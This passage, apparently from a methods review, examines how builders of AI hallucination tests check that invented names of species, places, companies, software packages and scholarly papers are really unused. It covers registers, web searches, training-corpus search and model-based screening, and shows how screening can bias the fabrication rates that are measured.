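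The models' result is mixed for catching fake references but bad for confirming that invented names are unused, because flagging a real paper as fake corresponds to failing to notice that a name is already in use. If 210 of 1,000 candidate names are real and a model makes errors at the same rates, it will pass about 95 of the real names and 774 of the others, so about 11% of the finished test set will be real. With the conventional program's error rates, the share is under 2%, but that program also rejects many more unused names. The comparison is rough because *HALLMARK* also includes real papers cited with wrong details, and because papers are much better documented than shops.

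The cause is a mistake in how the models combined the lookups. They tended to flag a reference as soon as any one database had no record of it, even though no database is complete. Imagine four databases that each contain 86% of real papers, with independent gaps. Only 0.86⁴, or 55%, of real papers are in all four, so a model that requires a match in every one will flag the other 45%. If it flagged a paper only when all four had no record, it would flag 0.14⁴, or fewer than one real paper in 2,000. Real databases share many of their gaps, so the true figure would be higher, but this is still the better rule. One good match is enough to show that a thing exists, so a failed lookup counts as evidence against it only if the other lookups fail too. *HALLMARK* attributes the high rate of false alarms to the lookup setup rather than the underlying model, which suggests that better instructions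 could fix much of the problem. Some lookups also failed because of technical faults, which the checker treated as "no record found".

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found related problems in legal documents. Its best system, an agent based on GPT-5, raised false alarms about real court cases that were missing from CourtListener, a free legal database. When a search found nothing useful, the agent often repeated the same query instead of trying another or concluding that the case did not exist. Of the faulty citations it missed, 36.7% were ones it had not finished checking within its 30-step limit. The agent also succeeded in ways a simple search would not have, such as finding more than ten typing errors in the original citations.

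Some tests of research agents reward a stronger conclusion than a search can support. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) asks agents about an invented report, and expects them to find no references to it and "formally deduce" that it does not exist. Agents are right to refuse to make up the contents, but one that learns to treat every empty search as proof could wrongly conclude that a real small bookshop with little web presence does not exist.

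It is safer to have an ordinary program send a fixed set of queries and save the results, and to use the model only to read them. The model then cannot skip a spelling or stop searching after one failure, and another tester can inspect what it read. The tester can send names the model labels uncertain to a person or drop them. The tester can also estimate the model's sensitivity by mixing in real but obscure entities without marking them as real.

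## Looking names up in registers and databases

A complete list can show that a thing does not exist, whereas a web search that finds nothing only makes its existence less likely. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) recognises 118 chemical elements. A tester who invents an element called "veltrium" can confirm that it does not exist by checking that it is not on IUPAC's list.

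Database researchers use the term *closed-world assumption* for the inference that something doesn't exist because it isn't on a list. Travellers make the same inference when they see no 3:15 train on a timetable and don't wait for one. It is safe only if the list is complete for the kind of thing and the date in question. Someone who made up "moscovium" in 2014 would not have found it among the elements, but IUPAC approved it as the name of element 115 in 2016.

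A name that is missing from a complete list may still appear in published text, as bixonimania does. Didymium is not in the periodic table, but nineteenth-century chemists thought it was an element before it turned out to be a mixture, and a model's training data may well include text about it.

No public list of everyone exists, so some testers check the names of invented people against Wikipedia instead. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources language models prefer, built fictional people from the 200 most frequent first and last names in US records. It dropped a combination, such as Natalie Kennedy, only if English Wikipedia had a page for it. Names this common almost certainly belong to real people, often hundreds of them. That does little harm in a study that only needs sources without a reputation. In a test of fabrication, the same check would show little more than that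 nobody famous has the name.

*Twin Worlds* (2026) describes a somewhat stronger check, which looks up invented people, places and organisations in an index of Wikipedia titles and a web corpus filtered by word frequency. The filter presumably removes rare words, so the check may miss the names of obscure firms. The made-up first word in organisation names like "Verathen Group" probably prevents more collisions with real names than the check does.

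Most registers are less complete than the list of elements and more complete than any list of people. It helps to ask whether a thing can exist without an entry. A limited company starts to exist when a registrar enters it, and nobody can install a package from npm, the main public store of JavaScript code, unless npm lists it. A beetle or a village can exist even if no database lists it. The sensitivity of a check for beetles or villages therefore cannot exceed the share of real ones in the database, and spelling differences lower it further.

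### Species and medicines

For MixedEntities, the larger part of their test, Bang and colleagues checked invented names against lists instead of searching the web. A program takes the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, swaps words between them, and keeps each new name only if it doesn't appear in the list that supplied its parts. This yields 2,000 names of each kind, 8,000 in all. They write that the procedure "eliminates the need for further internet searches".

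One of the results is *Penapis lusitanica*. The first word of a species name gives the genus, a group of related species, and the second identifies the species within it. *Penapis* is a real genus of bees from Chile, and *lusitanica* means "Portuguese", so the name is very unlikely to belong to a real species. Other swaps are riskier. The expected number of real species with a swapped name is roughly the number of species in the genus multiplied by the share of species that have the second word. For a genus of 5 species and a word that one species in 10,000 has, this is 0.0005. The plant genus *Astragalus* has about 3,000 species, so if one plant species in 1,000 were called *alpinus*, the expected number would be 3. *Astragalus alpinus* is a real plant. Swapped names will therefore match real species most often when they combine a large genus with a common descriptive word.

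The check catches such a collision only if the species is in the list. For animals, plants and bacteria, Bang and colleagues used the Integrated Taxonomic Information System (ITIS), a database set up by agencies in the United States, Canada and Mexico. They say it has over 145,000 records, which looks low because ITIS has for years listed hundreds of thousands of names. Either figure is far below the roughly two million species in the Catalogue of Life, which combines ITIS with many specialist databases. The Catalogue of Life is free to search, so it is worth using as a second check. It is also incomplete, because taxonomists describe well over 10,000 new species a year and adding them to the databases takes time.

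ITIS probably detects more of these collisions than its size suggests, because every genus in the test comes from ITIS, and a database that includes a genus often includes most of its species. Old names are harder to detect. Taxonomists sometimes move a species to another genus, but papers that use its earlier name remain in circulation, so a swapped name can match a real organism that current lists show under a different name. Still, random swaps rarely produce a real name. If 1% of them did and ITIS missed half of those, about 0.5% of the names in the finished set would be real.

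The check on medicines is harder to assess. Bang and colleagues used a list of 250,000 products, which they credit to an individual, Shudhanshu Singh, and describe as covering manufacturers worldwide. No regulator keeps a worldwide list of brands. The US Food and Drug Administration lists what it has approved for the American market, other countries have their own lists, and a drug's brand name may differ between countries. The World Health Organization maintains international generic names, so a tester can check an invented active ingredient much more thoroughly than an invented brand. If a list includes the dose in the name, exact matching may also wrongly classify a real brand at 250 milligrams as nonexistent because the list only has the 500-milligram tablet.

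All 13 models, including GPT-4o, fabricated more often about the swapped names than about the names that language models had generated. Collisions can't plausibly explain GPT-4o's gap, since more than half of the swapped names would have to be real. A more likely reason is that the models recognised one half of the name.

### Bacteria

Lists of bacterial names are closer to complete than lists of animal names. A bacterial name becomes official only when the *International Journal of Systematic and Evolutionary Microbiology* publishes it, either in a paper or in a list of names that first appeared elsewhere. The LPSN database collects these names. If a name is not in LPSN, it is quite safe to conclude that no bacterium officially has it.

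A bacterial name that is missing from a register may still have been used. Bacteriologists started over in 1980 with an approved list of a few thousand names, and many older names lost their standing but remain in earlier papers. Researchers also give provisional names to bacteria they have detected but cannot grow in a laboratory. Either kind of name may appear in a language model's training data.

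Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, a project at Germany's Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research, tested 57 models on 200 invented bacteria. They made fifty names with each of four recipes:

- two English words, as in "Blue Apple"
- two Latin words, as in "Corpus magnum"
- a real genus with an invented species, as in "Escherichia phantasmus"
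- an invented genus with a real species word, as in "Pseudobacterium coli"

The recipes were meant to produce names ranging from obviously fake to convincing, but they also carry different risks. *Escherichia* is a small and famous genus, so a check can easily rule out a species called *phantasmus*. With an invented genus, the main risk is that somebody used the name long ago. The English names can't be valid bacterial names, but many of them belong to something else. "Silver Pine", one of the fifty, is the common name of a New Zealand conifer. A database of bacteria would not reveal that, and a model's answer about it could be true.

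Münch and colleagues state that the Latin-looking names are absent from LPSN, the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), the American culture collection ATCC and "every other recognised database". They don't report how many candidates they rejected, and they note that microbiology has no single comprehensive source. The three named sources overlap a good deal. ATCC lists the strains it stocks, so it can add little to LPSN's list of all official names. NCBI's taxonomy is a more useful second check because it includes many organisms that researchers have sequenced but not officially named.

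The strongest models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge of the invented bacteria in at most 0.5% of answers, and the weakest did so in about 65%. With 200 names, a single undetected real bacterium would make up 0.5% of the set, which is as large as the strongest models' entire error rate. If claims of "limited" knowledge also count, the range runs from about 0.5% to 92%. That range is less meaningful because one of the three versions of the question had no "no information" option, so a model that followed the instructions had to claim some knowledge.

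### Places

The usual register for places is GeoNames, a free database of more than 11 million places. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses invented cities in statements that a model has no grounds to believe or disbelieve, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The names come from an earlier dataset, whose makers had checked GeoNames and then searched the web.

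The details of that screening are in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad. A program learned which groups of letters tend to follow one another in real names and used these patterns to generate new ones. It made cities, countries, medicines and diseases, and each kind went through two checks:

| Kind | Generated | First check | Left after first check | Left after web search |
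|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 500 | GeoNames | 310 | 219 |
| Countries | 250 | GeoNames | 238 | 138 |
| Medicines | 500 | Software that recognises chemical names | 315 | 243 |
| Diseases | 200 | The researchers' own list of diseases | 181 | 131 |

A GeoNames search eliminated 190 of the 500 cities (38%). The program had often reassembled the name of an existing place, which is a risk of imitating real names closely. If all 190 were real places and GeoNames detects 90% of the real places among such candidates, the program had produced about 211 of them. About 21 of the 310 remaining names (7%) were then still real, so a second check was worthwhile.

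The web search removed another 91 cities, but these may not all be real cities that GeoNames had missed, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also dropped a name if Google returned a city that differed from it by one or two letters. The figures for countries suggest that such near matches were common. The search removed 100 of the 238 invented countries that had passed the GeoNames check. GeoNames surely includes every country, so most of those 100 names must have merely resembled a real one. Counting exact and near matches separately would have shown how many places GeoNames missed.

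GeoNames is most likely to miss very small settlements, informal neighbourhood names, and historical names. Its field for alternative names helps when a place name has several spellings, as is common with names transliterated from Arabic or Russian, but the field contains only the spellings that someone has entered. Users can edit the database, so it also contains mistakes, which can produce false matches.

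The first check on medicines was weaker because it used software that classifies words by whether they look like chemicals, rather than a register. The software may well reject an invented name with a typical ending and pass a real brand name that doesn't look like a chemical. The choice is a little surprising, since Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had taken their real medicines from DrugBank, a large drug database that they could have searched. One invented medicine that passed both checks is "Alumil", which is also the name of a Greek manufacturer of aluminium windows and doors. This is a collision only if a medicine has the name too, but the word might appear many times in a model's training data.

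Dies and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee every invented name is absent from the models' training text. They call their statements "intentionally unfamiliar" and don't treat them as a direct test of what a model was trained on, which is sensible given the names' history.

### Companies, laws and court cases

A country's company register lists every company in the legal sense, since a company can't exist without being on it. But most probes about businesses concern shops, restaurants or brands, which may not appear there under their own names. Storyhouse, the supposed bookstore in Hong Kong, could belong to a company with a different name, and a search of the company register for "Storyhouse" would then find nothing. In Britain, sole traders don't have to register with Companies House. Hong Kong requires almost everyone who runs a business to register it, including sole traders,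 so its business register would be a better place to look for the shop than its company register.

The United States has no national company register. Firms register with individual states, often with Delaware even if they operate elsewhere, so a tester may have to search several. Registers also produce false matches, because many of the companies on them have never traded. A tester who finds a dormant "Storyhouse Limited" with no shop and no website could reasonably keep the name when testing a model that works from memory, although dropping it is simpler.

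Invented bill numbers are easy to check because legislatures keep thorough records, but they are also likely to match real bills. The US House of Representatives numbers its bills in order, starts again at H.R. 1 every two years, and regularly gets past 5,000. An invented "H.R. 2417" therefore matches a real bill in every recent Congress. A number above the most recent bill's is unused, but the House may reach it later.

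An invented title is safer but harder to look up. A long act can contain several smaller acts, each with its own title, and people often use a nickname, such as Obamacare for the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act. Congress.gov, the official site for US federal legislation, doesn't cover state or city laws. To check a question about "the Clean Rivers Act" that doesn't name a legislature, the tester would have to search the statutes of every English-speaking country and all their states and provinces. If the question includes the legislature and the year, the tester only has to check that legislature's acts for that year.

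Court cases have no comparable list. Many trial courts don't publish their decisions, and many lawsuits settle without one. CourtListener, the free database whose gaps caused false alarms in *Who Checks the Citations?*, is a useful first check, but an empty result is weak evidence that a case doesn't exist. Case names also vary. Artemus Jones's libel suit was *Jones v. Hulton* in the Court of Appeal and *Hulton v. Jones* in the House of Lords, and an exact search for one version can miss the other. An invented case name that combines two common surnames almost certainly matches a real case somewhere.

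Printed law reports allow a stricter test. A traditional American citation gives the volume and page on which a case begins. If a different case is on that page, the citation is false, and no further search is needed to show this. However, a real case with the same name may be in another volume.

### Scholarly papers

Four large indexes cover much of the scholarly literature, but each has different gaps. Crossref registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers, so it misses works that have no DOI or have one from another agency. OpenAlex starts from Crossref's records and adds others from sources such as university repositories. Semantic Scholar covers more than 200 million papers, according to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), which presents a tool that looks up references only there. Google Scholar collects papers directly from the web and is the most likely of the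 four to include a thesis or a small foreign journal, but it has no official interface for programs.

Google Scholar is also more prone to false matches, because it creates entries for works it has found only in the reference lists of other papers. Fiorillo (2026) warns in *Confabulated references in the age of AI* that references invented by language models could become "phantom entries" in Google Scholar or in Scopus, a commercial index. A tester should therefore look for the paper itself or a publisher's page before deciding that an invented title belongs to a real paper.

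Several free tools look up references automatically and flag those that seem not to exist. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five of them on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were real and correct, and 33 were invented or had another fault, such as the wrong authors. The table includes two specialised sources, DBLP for computer science and the ACL Anthology for language processing research.

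| Tool | Where it looks | Correct references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Faulty references caught (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | ACL Anthology, DBLP and preprints | 20 (28%) | 18 (55%) |
| Hallucinator | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, PubMed and at least five others | 28 (39%) | 29 (88%) |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | 34 (48%) | 31 (94%) |
| RefChecker | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, DBLP and ACL Anthology | 36 (51%) | 32 (97%) |
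| HalRef | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and DBLP | 53 (75%) | 24 (73%) |

As in *HALLMARK*, the wrongly flagged references matter most to a tester because they correspond to missed collisions. On these figures, the best of the five would miss more than a quarter of real papers, and the worst three quarters.

Gaps in the indexes can't be the main reason. HalluCiteChecker searches the fewest sources and wrongly flagged the fewest references, while CheckIfExist and HalRef share three large indexes but differ by 19 in how many references they wrongly flagged. The tools differ in how they extract references from a PDF and in how closely the details must match. HalRef looks for agreement between databases, which resembles the mistake that the language models made in *HALLMARK*. Its makers also designed it for papers in one conference format. Badalova and Mayr also mention that the databases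 limit the number of queries. Their sample has only 104 references, 65 of them from a single document, so the ranking could easily change.

A much larger study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It compared only the titles and allowed small differences. Together, the two indexes contained matches for 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to news articles and other sources that the indexes don't aim to cover, which reduced the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again, more carefully, reduced it to 1.54%. More than two thirds of the apparent gaps had come from poor extraction or non-academic sources.

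A tester who has just invented a title doesn't need to extract it from a PDF, so the miss rate for a clean title in both indexes should be nearer to 1.5% than to the best tool's 28%. It may even be lower than 1.5%, because some of the unmatched references in the study were themselves invented. However, the rate is probably higher for papers that nobody has cited, and all the real papers in the study had at least one citation.

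Zhao and colleagues finally looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar, and some still had no match. The share without a match was fairly stable until late 2022, before language models were widely used, so the researchers attribute that level to formatting problems and to real works outside the main indexes. They count only the increase since then as evidence of invented references and don't declare any individual reference fake. This works for estimating a total, but a tester has to decide about each title separately and can't be certain about any of them even after searching three indexes.

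Avoiding short, generic titles makes that decision easier, since someone has very likely written a paper called "A Survey of Deep Learning Methods". If the probe also gives authors and a year, a different paper with the same title isn't strictly a collision, but a model may describe that paper instead of the invented one.

### Software packages

The closed-world assumption suits software packages (reusable code that programmers download) unusually well. Most programming languages have one main public registry, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust. A request to install a package by name goes to that registry, so a package that isn't there can't be installed in the normal way. A lookup takes a fraction of a second and gives a clear yes or no.

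Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, used this method for a test with 270 programming requests that nobody can fulfil. Some ask for something mathematically impossible. Others involve invented packages, whose names the researchers checked against saved copies of the registries. Each request of this second kind comes with a one-sentence memo that gives the package's name and the registry it is absent from. For example, one request asks for code that uses the Rust package "serde_ultra", and its memo says that crates.io has never had a package of that name. The language model that judges the answers also sees the memo, so if the package did exist, the judge would probably mark down a correct answer about it, as in Jung and Gonen's test.

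The 17 models in the test fabricated code for 94% of the requests with invented npm packages and 87% of those with invented Rust packages. They accepted a misspelled version of a real package name in only 14% of their answers.

The memo is a good model for other kinds of entity because it states exactly what is supposed to be missing and from where, so anyone can repeat the lookup. It would be better with a date and the version of the saved registry, since Dasu and colleagues acknowledge that their answers depend on what the registries contained when they built the test. Anyone can register an unregistered name later, including attackers who hope programmers will install it.

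Some of the invented items have no central registry. One request mentions a file that supposedly belongs to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and this can be checked in OpenSSL's source code. Go, a programming language from Google, lets programmers install packages directly from the sites that host the code, so its public index can be incomplete. Companies also run private registries, but their contents are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

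Even with a complete registry, a tester can miss a real package by looking up the wrong form of its name. Python programmers load the image-processing package OpenCV by writing "cv2", but PyPI lists it as "opencv-python". A tester can also miss packages that were deleted from the registry years ago, which a model may have learned about from old tutorials. Checking an older copy of the registry as well would catch many of these.

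False matches occur too. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models in the test, recommended a package called "pywfm" for reading files from an oscilloscope. PyPI has a package of that name, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. A program that checked only the name would have counted the recommendation as correct. Somebody has to read the description in the registry to find out whether the package that the model described exists.

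## Searching training text and asking the model itself

Web searches and registers help a tester check whether a name belongs to something real. When a model works from memory, it matters more whether the name appeared in its training text, and searching that text comes closest to settling this.

Training text runs to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so reading all of it for each name would take too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes faster search software, also called infini-gram. The software lists every position in the text and sorts the positions by the words that follow them, like entries in a dictionary. All the places where "Delta Air train crash" occurs are then next to each other in the list. The software finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, then calculates the number of occurrences from the distance between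 the two. In a list of 2.6 trillion positions, it takes about 41 halvings to find each end. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

### How PHANTOMBENCH makes and filters its names

Jung and Gonen used infini-gram to check the names in *PHANTOMBENCH*. To make technical terms, their program joined the start of one word to the end of another, turning "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term with these blends or with words from other real terms, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, it combined a phrase that many real names share, such as "Battle for", with something rarer, such as "Wagner".

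They used Infini-gram to search for each generated name in Dolma v1.7, an open collection of web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopedias with more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Infini-gram is case-sensitive, so they searched for four forms of each name (as generated, all capitals, each word capitalised, and all lowercase) and discarded any name that matched in any form. This left 62,411 names: 36,901 terms and 25,510 events, places and works. They don't report how many names the search removed, so readers can't tell how often the program generated a name already in use.

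The four forms miss some of the ways a term can be written. "Levamisole dermatitis", one of the terms, was generated in lowercase, so two of its four forms are identical, and none matches the term at the start of a sentence, where only the first word has a capital. Differences in punctuation and word order also cause misses. A search for "Dock Hill miners' strike" won't find pages that leave out the apostrophe or write "the strike at Dock Hill". These gaps are probably harmless for anything the collection mentions often, since at least one mention is likely to have the expected form. They matter more for things mentioned only once or twice, but a model is unlikely to have learned much from those. A newer tool, *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), can search collections of this size while allowing for replaced, added or missing words. It should catch some of the variants, but somebody would have to read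 the extra false matches.

Jung and Gonen also had two fluent English speakers rate a sample of the names for plausibility and specificity on five-point scales, but the raters did not check whether the names exist. The raters found the invented events and works less specific than rare real ones, averaging 2.64 against 3.62. The evidence that the names are unused therefore comes from the corpus search and the low odds of recreating a real name by chance. Jung and Gonen describe nonexistence as "verifiable by construction", which is too strong, since they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that some of the concepts may exist without appearing in the collection.

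### Whether the collection matches the model

Jung and Gonen tested 21 models but identify only OLMo-7B as having trained on Dolma v1.7. If a search of Dolma doesn't find a name, that is good evidence that the name was not in OLMo-7B's main training text, although it could still be in the smaller batches of text that developers usually add later to teach a model to follow instructions. For the other models, the evidence is indirect. Most developers draw on similar web pages, so a name that never occurs in Dolma's 2.3 trillion tokens is probably rare or absent in their text too, but outsiders usually can't check. Dies and colleagues preferred generated names to obscure real ones partly because nobody can tell whether the obscure ones were in a model's training text.

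Dolma v1.7 also ends in 2023, and several of the tested models are newer. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched collections of different ages for questions from 24 widely used tests. None of the 30 questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, appeared largely intact in a collection that ended in 2022, but three did in a web crawl from January 2025. However, the older collection contained 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the newer crawl contained 13.5%, probably because the older collection was larger and drew on a decade of crawls. A tester should therefore search both older and newer collections.

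Xu and colleagues' tool covers about 46 terabytes of text, including crawls from January to March 2025, so it could extend the check on *PHANTOMBENCH* by more than a year. Its searches are still case-sensitive. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, it matches queries character by character, so it can find a name inside a longer word. For example, a search for the invented medicine "Alumil" would also count mentions of Alumilite, a brand of casting resin.

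A tester who can choose the model can avoid much of the uncertainty by picking one whose training text is searchable. infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists a searchable index of about 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, so a tester can search the text that model was trained on. Testers can conclude little for certain about a closed model such as Gemini from a search of Dolma v1.7.

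### Counting synthetic names in The Pile

In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) studied whether a model's internal signals differ for familiar and unfamiliar names, and chose their models with this in mind. They used the Pythia models, which were trained only on The Pile, a public collection that ends in 2020. They used Google's Gemma 4 31B to replace the real names in factual statements with invented ones of a similar background. For the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper, for example, it had to supply other Australian-sounding names.

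To check the invented names, they sampled 1,000 names for each relation in their data, such as "was born in" or "has headquarters in", and used infini-gram to count how often each name appeared in The Pile. Half the names were real and half were invented. Across relations, the median count ranged from 112 to 1,989 for real names and from 0 to 2 for invented ones.

The gap is large, but a median gives little information about individual names. If the median is 2, at least half of the synthetic names for that relation occur twice or more, and Jung and Gonen's rule would have discarded all of those. Even if the median is 0, nearly half of the names could occur in the text, some of them often.

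Srinivas and colleagues also searched the validation part of The Pile, which is roughly a thousandth of the size of the main part. The median count for synthetic names there was always 0, but this is weak evidence because the median for real names was only 0 to 2. A name that occurs 112 times in the main part should occur only about 0.1 times in the validation part.

The main experiment suggests that synthetic names found in the training text may have affected the results. Srinivas and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell real names from synthetic ones using a model's internal signals. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random real name above a random synthetic one, so guessing would score 50%. The score was generally above 90% for models with more than two billion parameters. It was lowest for people in statements about where they were born or died, the group whose synthetic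 names also occurred most often in The Pile.

They tentatively suggest that the two facts are connected, because if a supposedly unknown name was in the training text, the classifier has to separate two familiar names. That is plausible, but people's names differ from company names in other ways. Gemma probably combined common first names and surnames, which could make a full name seem familiar even if it never appeared in the model's training text. Rerunning the classifier without the synthetic names that had matches would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

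The search estimated how common the problem was, but the affected names were not removed. Srinivas and colleagues say there were too many names to check individually, which is not very convincing, because Jung and Gonen ran four searches for each of more than 60,000 names. At 20 milliseconds a search, 250,000 searches take under an hour and a half. Storage is a bigger obstacle to running infini-gram locally, since its index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 18 terabytes for Dolma v1.7, but a public interface makes a local copy unnecessary.

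A tester also has to decide how many matches are too many. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) searched a model's training text for people named in a set of documents and treated a name as unseen if it occurred fewer than 100 times. Jung and Gonen's limit was zero. A limit of 100 allows for chance matches, which are common with people's names, but it could also let through someone who has dozens of informative pages about them. As with web searches, zero is the safer limit for names that are easy to replace, but for people's names the tester needs to read the matches.

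### Asking a model whether the name is real

If the training text is not available, a tester can ask a language model whether it recognises the name. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used this check in *DataDignity* on invented encyclopedia articles. They planned to train models on the articles and trace each answer back to the article it came from, so they needed topics that the models had not already read about. Three language models wrote the articles. A language model then received only each article's title and had to answer "Yes" if the topic was real and documented, or "No" if it was made up. The researchers discarded titles that got a "Yes", and the final collection has 3,537 articles.

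The check takes little compute and can catch a famous name that the writing model reused. But the question doesn't allow an answer such as "I don't know", so a real but obscure topic will probably get a "No". A title can also be too vague to identify the topic without the article. If the agent that invents the names for *MemoReason* lacks web access, it can check them only against the same memory that produced them.

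Models also differ widely in how often they accept invented names as real. When Jung and Gonen asked models whether the names in *PHANTOMBENCH* existed, Gemma 3 12B wrongly accepted an average of 46.5% of them, and Qwen 3 8B only 4.8%. Used as a filter, Gemma would discard nearly half of the usable invented names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise researchers and other people, similarly found that smaller open models were more likely to make up details about fictional people, while the most advanced models almost always declined to recognise them.

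A "Yes" is therefore hard to interpret, because the model could have been trained on text about a real entity or could be hallucinating, which is the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are real, and the screening model answers "Yes" for 60% of these and for 20% of the invented ones. Discarding every "Yes" removes 30 real entities and 190 invented ones. The share of real entities among the remaining candidates falls from 5% to 2.6%, but 86% of the discarded names were invented and could have been used.

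### How the filter lowers the fabrication rate

Losing sound names would do little harm if they were a random sample, but a name that one model mistakes for something real is likely to fool similar models too. The filter then removes the very names most likely to draw a fabrication. Let F be the share of invented names about which the tested model fabricates, G the share that the screening model accepts as real, and C the share for which both happen. After the filter has removed every name that the screening model accepts, the measured fabrication rate is

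$$F_{\text{after}} = \frac{F - C}{1 - G}$$

Take 1,000 names that are all truly invented. The tested model fabricates about 300 of them, and the screening model accepts 200. The result depends on how many names the two groups share:

| Screening model | Discarded names that would have drawn a fabrication | Measured rate on the remaining 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Its errors are unrelated to the tested model's | 60 of 200 | 240 (30%) |
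| It makes similar errors | 150 of 200 | 150 (18.8%) |
| It is the tested model, and fabricates about every name it accepts | 200 of 200 | 100 (12.5%) |

The tested model is equally prone to fabrication in all three rows. None of the discarded names was real, so the lower rates do not come from removing real entities.

Jung and Gonen's results suggest how large the effect could be. On average, Mistral 7B accepted 22.8% of their invented names as real, and made up a meaning for 50.5% when asked what they meant. If it always made up a meaning for the names it accepted, removing those names from its test would reduce the 50.5% to about 36%. The reduction would be smaller if it made up meanings for only some of them.

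The effect can also change how models compare. Suppose two models each fabricate details for about 30% of the names, and one of them, or a close relative, did the screening. That model will look more reliable on the remaining names because the filter removed more of its mistakes than the other model's.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* tests whether training a model on false documents makes it more likely to treat unrelated invented things as real. The researchers first checked the invented entities on the web. Then, for each entity, they measured how strongly two models without this training, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, favoured the word "real" over words such as "fictional" or "imaginary". They dropped any entity for which either model gave "real" a probability above 50%.

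This filter removed 5 of 156 candidates, four made-up entities and one from fiction, all because of Llama. The final set has 47 made-up entities, so Llama had misjudged 4 of the original 51 (7.8%) and, by the same measure, none of those that remain. If the goal had been to measure how often the untreated Llama accepts invented entities, the filter would have removed every error.

The filter probably did little damage to their experiment. They used the same entities to compare two ways of training the same model, so the filter is unlikely to explain a large difference between the two. It may slightly exaggerate how much either method worsened the model's judgement, because it removed the untreated model's worst mistakes from the baseline. They also kept only 7 of 15 question wordings, choosing those that best separated real from made-up entities in the untreated models, which could have a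 similar effect.

*Twin Worlds* goes further and screens the names with all three of the models it tests. It asks each model what it knows about a name and whether the name is real, and keeps the name only if all three explicitly answer that they don't recognise it. This suits the study, which substitutes the names for real ones in documents and needs them to have no associations for the models. The same list would be almost useless for measuring fabrication. If a fabrication test repeated the screening questions, all three models would score close to zero, because the filter had already removed every name they claimed to know.

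A tester can still use a model to look for collisions without letting its answers alone decide which names to use. If the model answers "Yes" for a name, the tester should search further instead of rejecting the name automatically. The tester can ask the model for details, such as an employer, a street or a year, and look them up. If the details lead to a real entity, the tester must remove the name. Otherwise the name should stay, because the model probably made the details up.

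The details must be impossible to guess from the name. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, a judge gave credit only for facts it could verify. Invented people scored at most 0.02 for recognition, but invented papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess the topic and a likely place of publication. If a model correctly guesses that a paper called "Curriculum Distillation Under Label Scarcity" is about machine learning, that does not suggest the paper exists.

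## Names that nearly match something real

An invented name can pass a web search, a register lookup and a search of training text, and still be so close to something real that a model's answer about it is partly true. A *near-homonym* is a real name that resembles the invented one, or is identical to it but belongs to a different kind of thing. If a model accurately describes the real thing, a judge told that the entity does not exist will often count the description as fabrication.

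An invented name can relate to real things in several ways:

| Relation | Invented entity | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Same name, same kind of thing | Storyhouse, a bookstore in Hong Kong | A bookseller there, if one trades under that name |
| Same name, another kind of thing | Alumil, a medicine | Alumil, a maker of aluminium windows |
| Similar spelling, same kind of thing | Norminsk, a city | Norilsk, a city in Siberia |
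| Real component in an invented whole | "Serum neurostatin", a blood test | Neurostatin, a molecule found in the brain |
| Description that something real satisfies | "Ava Tropical depression" | Two storms named Ava |

Only the bookstore would be a clear collision. A model asked about Norminsk might treat the name as a typo and describe Norilsk. Jung and Gonen count this as an abstention if the response states that assumption. Giving Norilsk's population as Norminsk's is an error, but the model has confused two names rather than made up the number.

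### Descriptions that fit something real

Searches are worst at finding a real thing that fits an invented description, because people may never have written the exact phrase. *PHANTOMBENCH* includes "Ava Tropical depression" among its invented natural disasters. But a hurricane named Ava crossed the eastern Pacific in June 1973, and Cyclone Ava struck Madagascar in January 2018. Such storms pass through a weaker stage, called a tropical depression, as they build. A model that dates the Ava tropical depression to January 2018 is therefore arguably right, but the test would mark its answer as a fabrication.

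The name generator took the rarer part of each invented event's name from real events in the same category, so "Ava" may well have come from one of these storms. If so, other names among the 300 natural disasters could have the same problem. Exact matching wouldn't reveal it, since people write "Cyclone Ava" or "Hurricane Ava".

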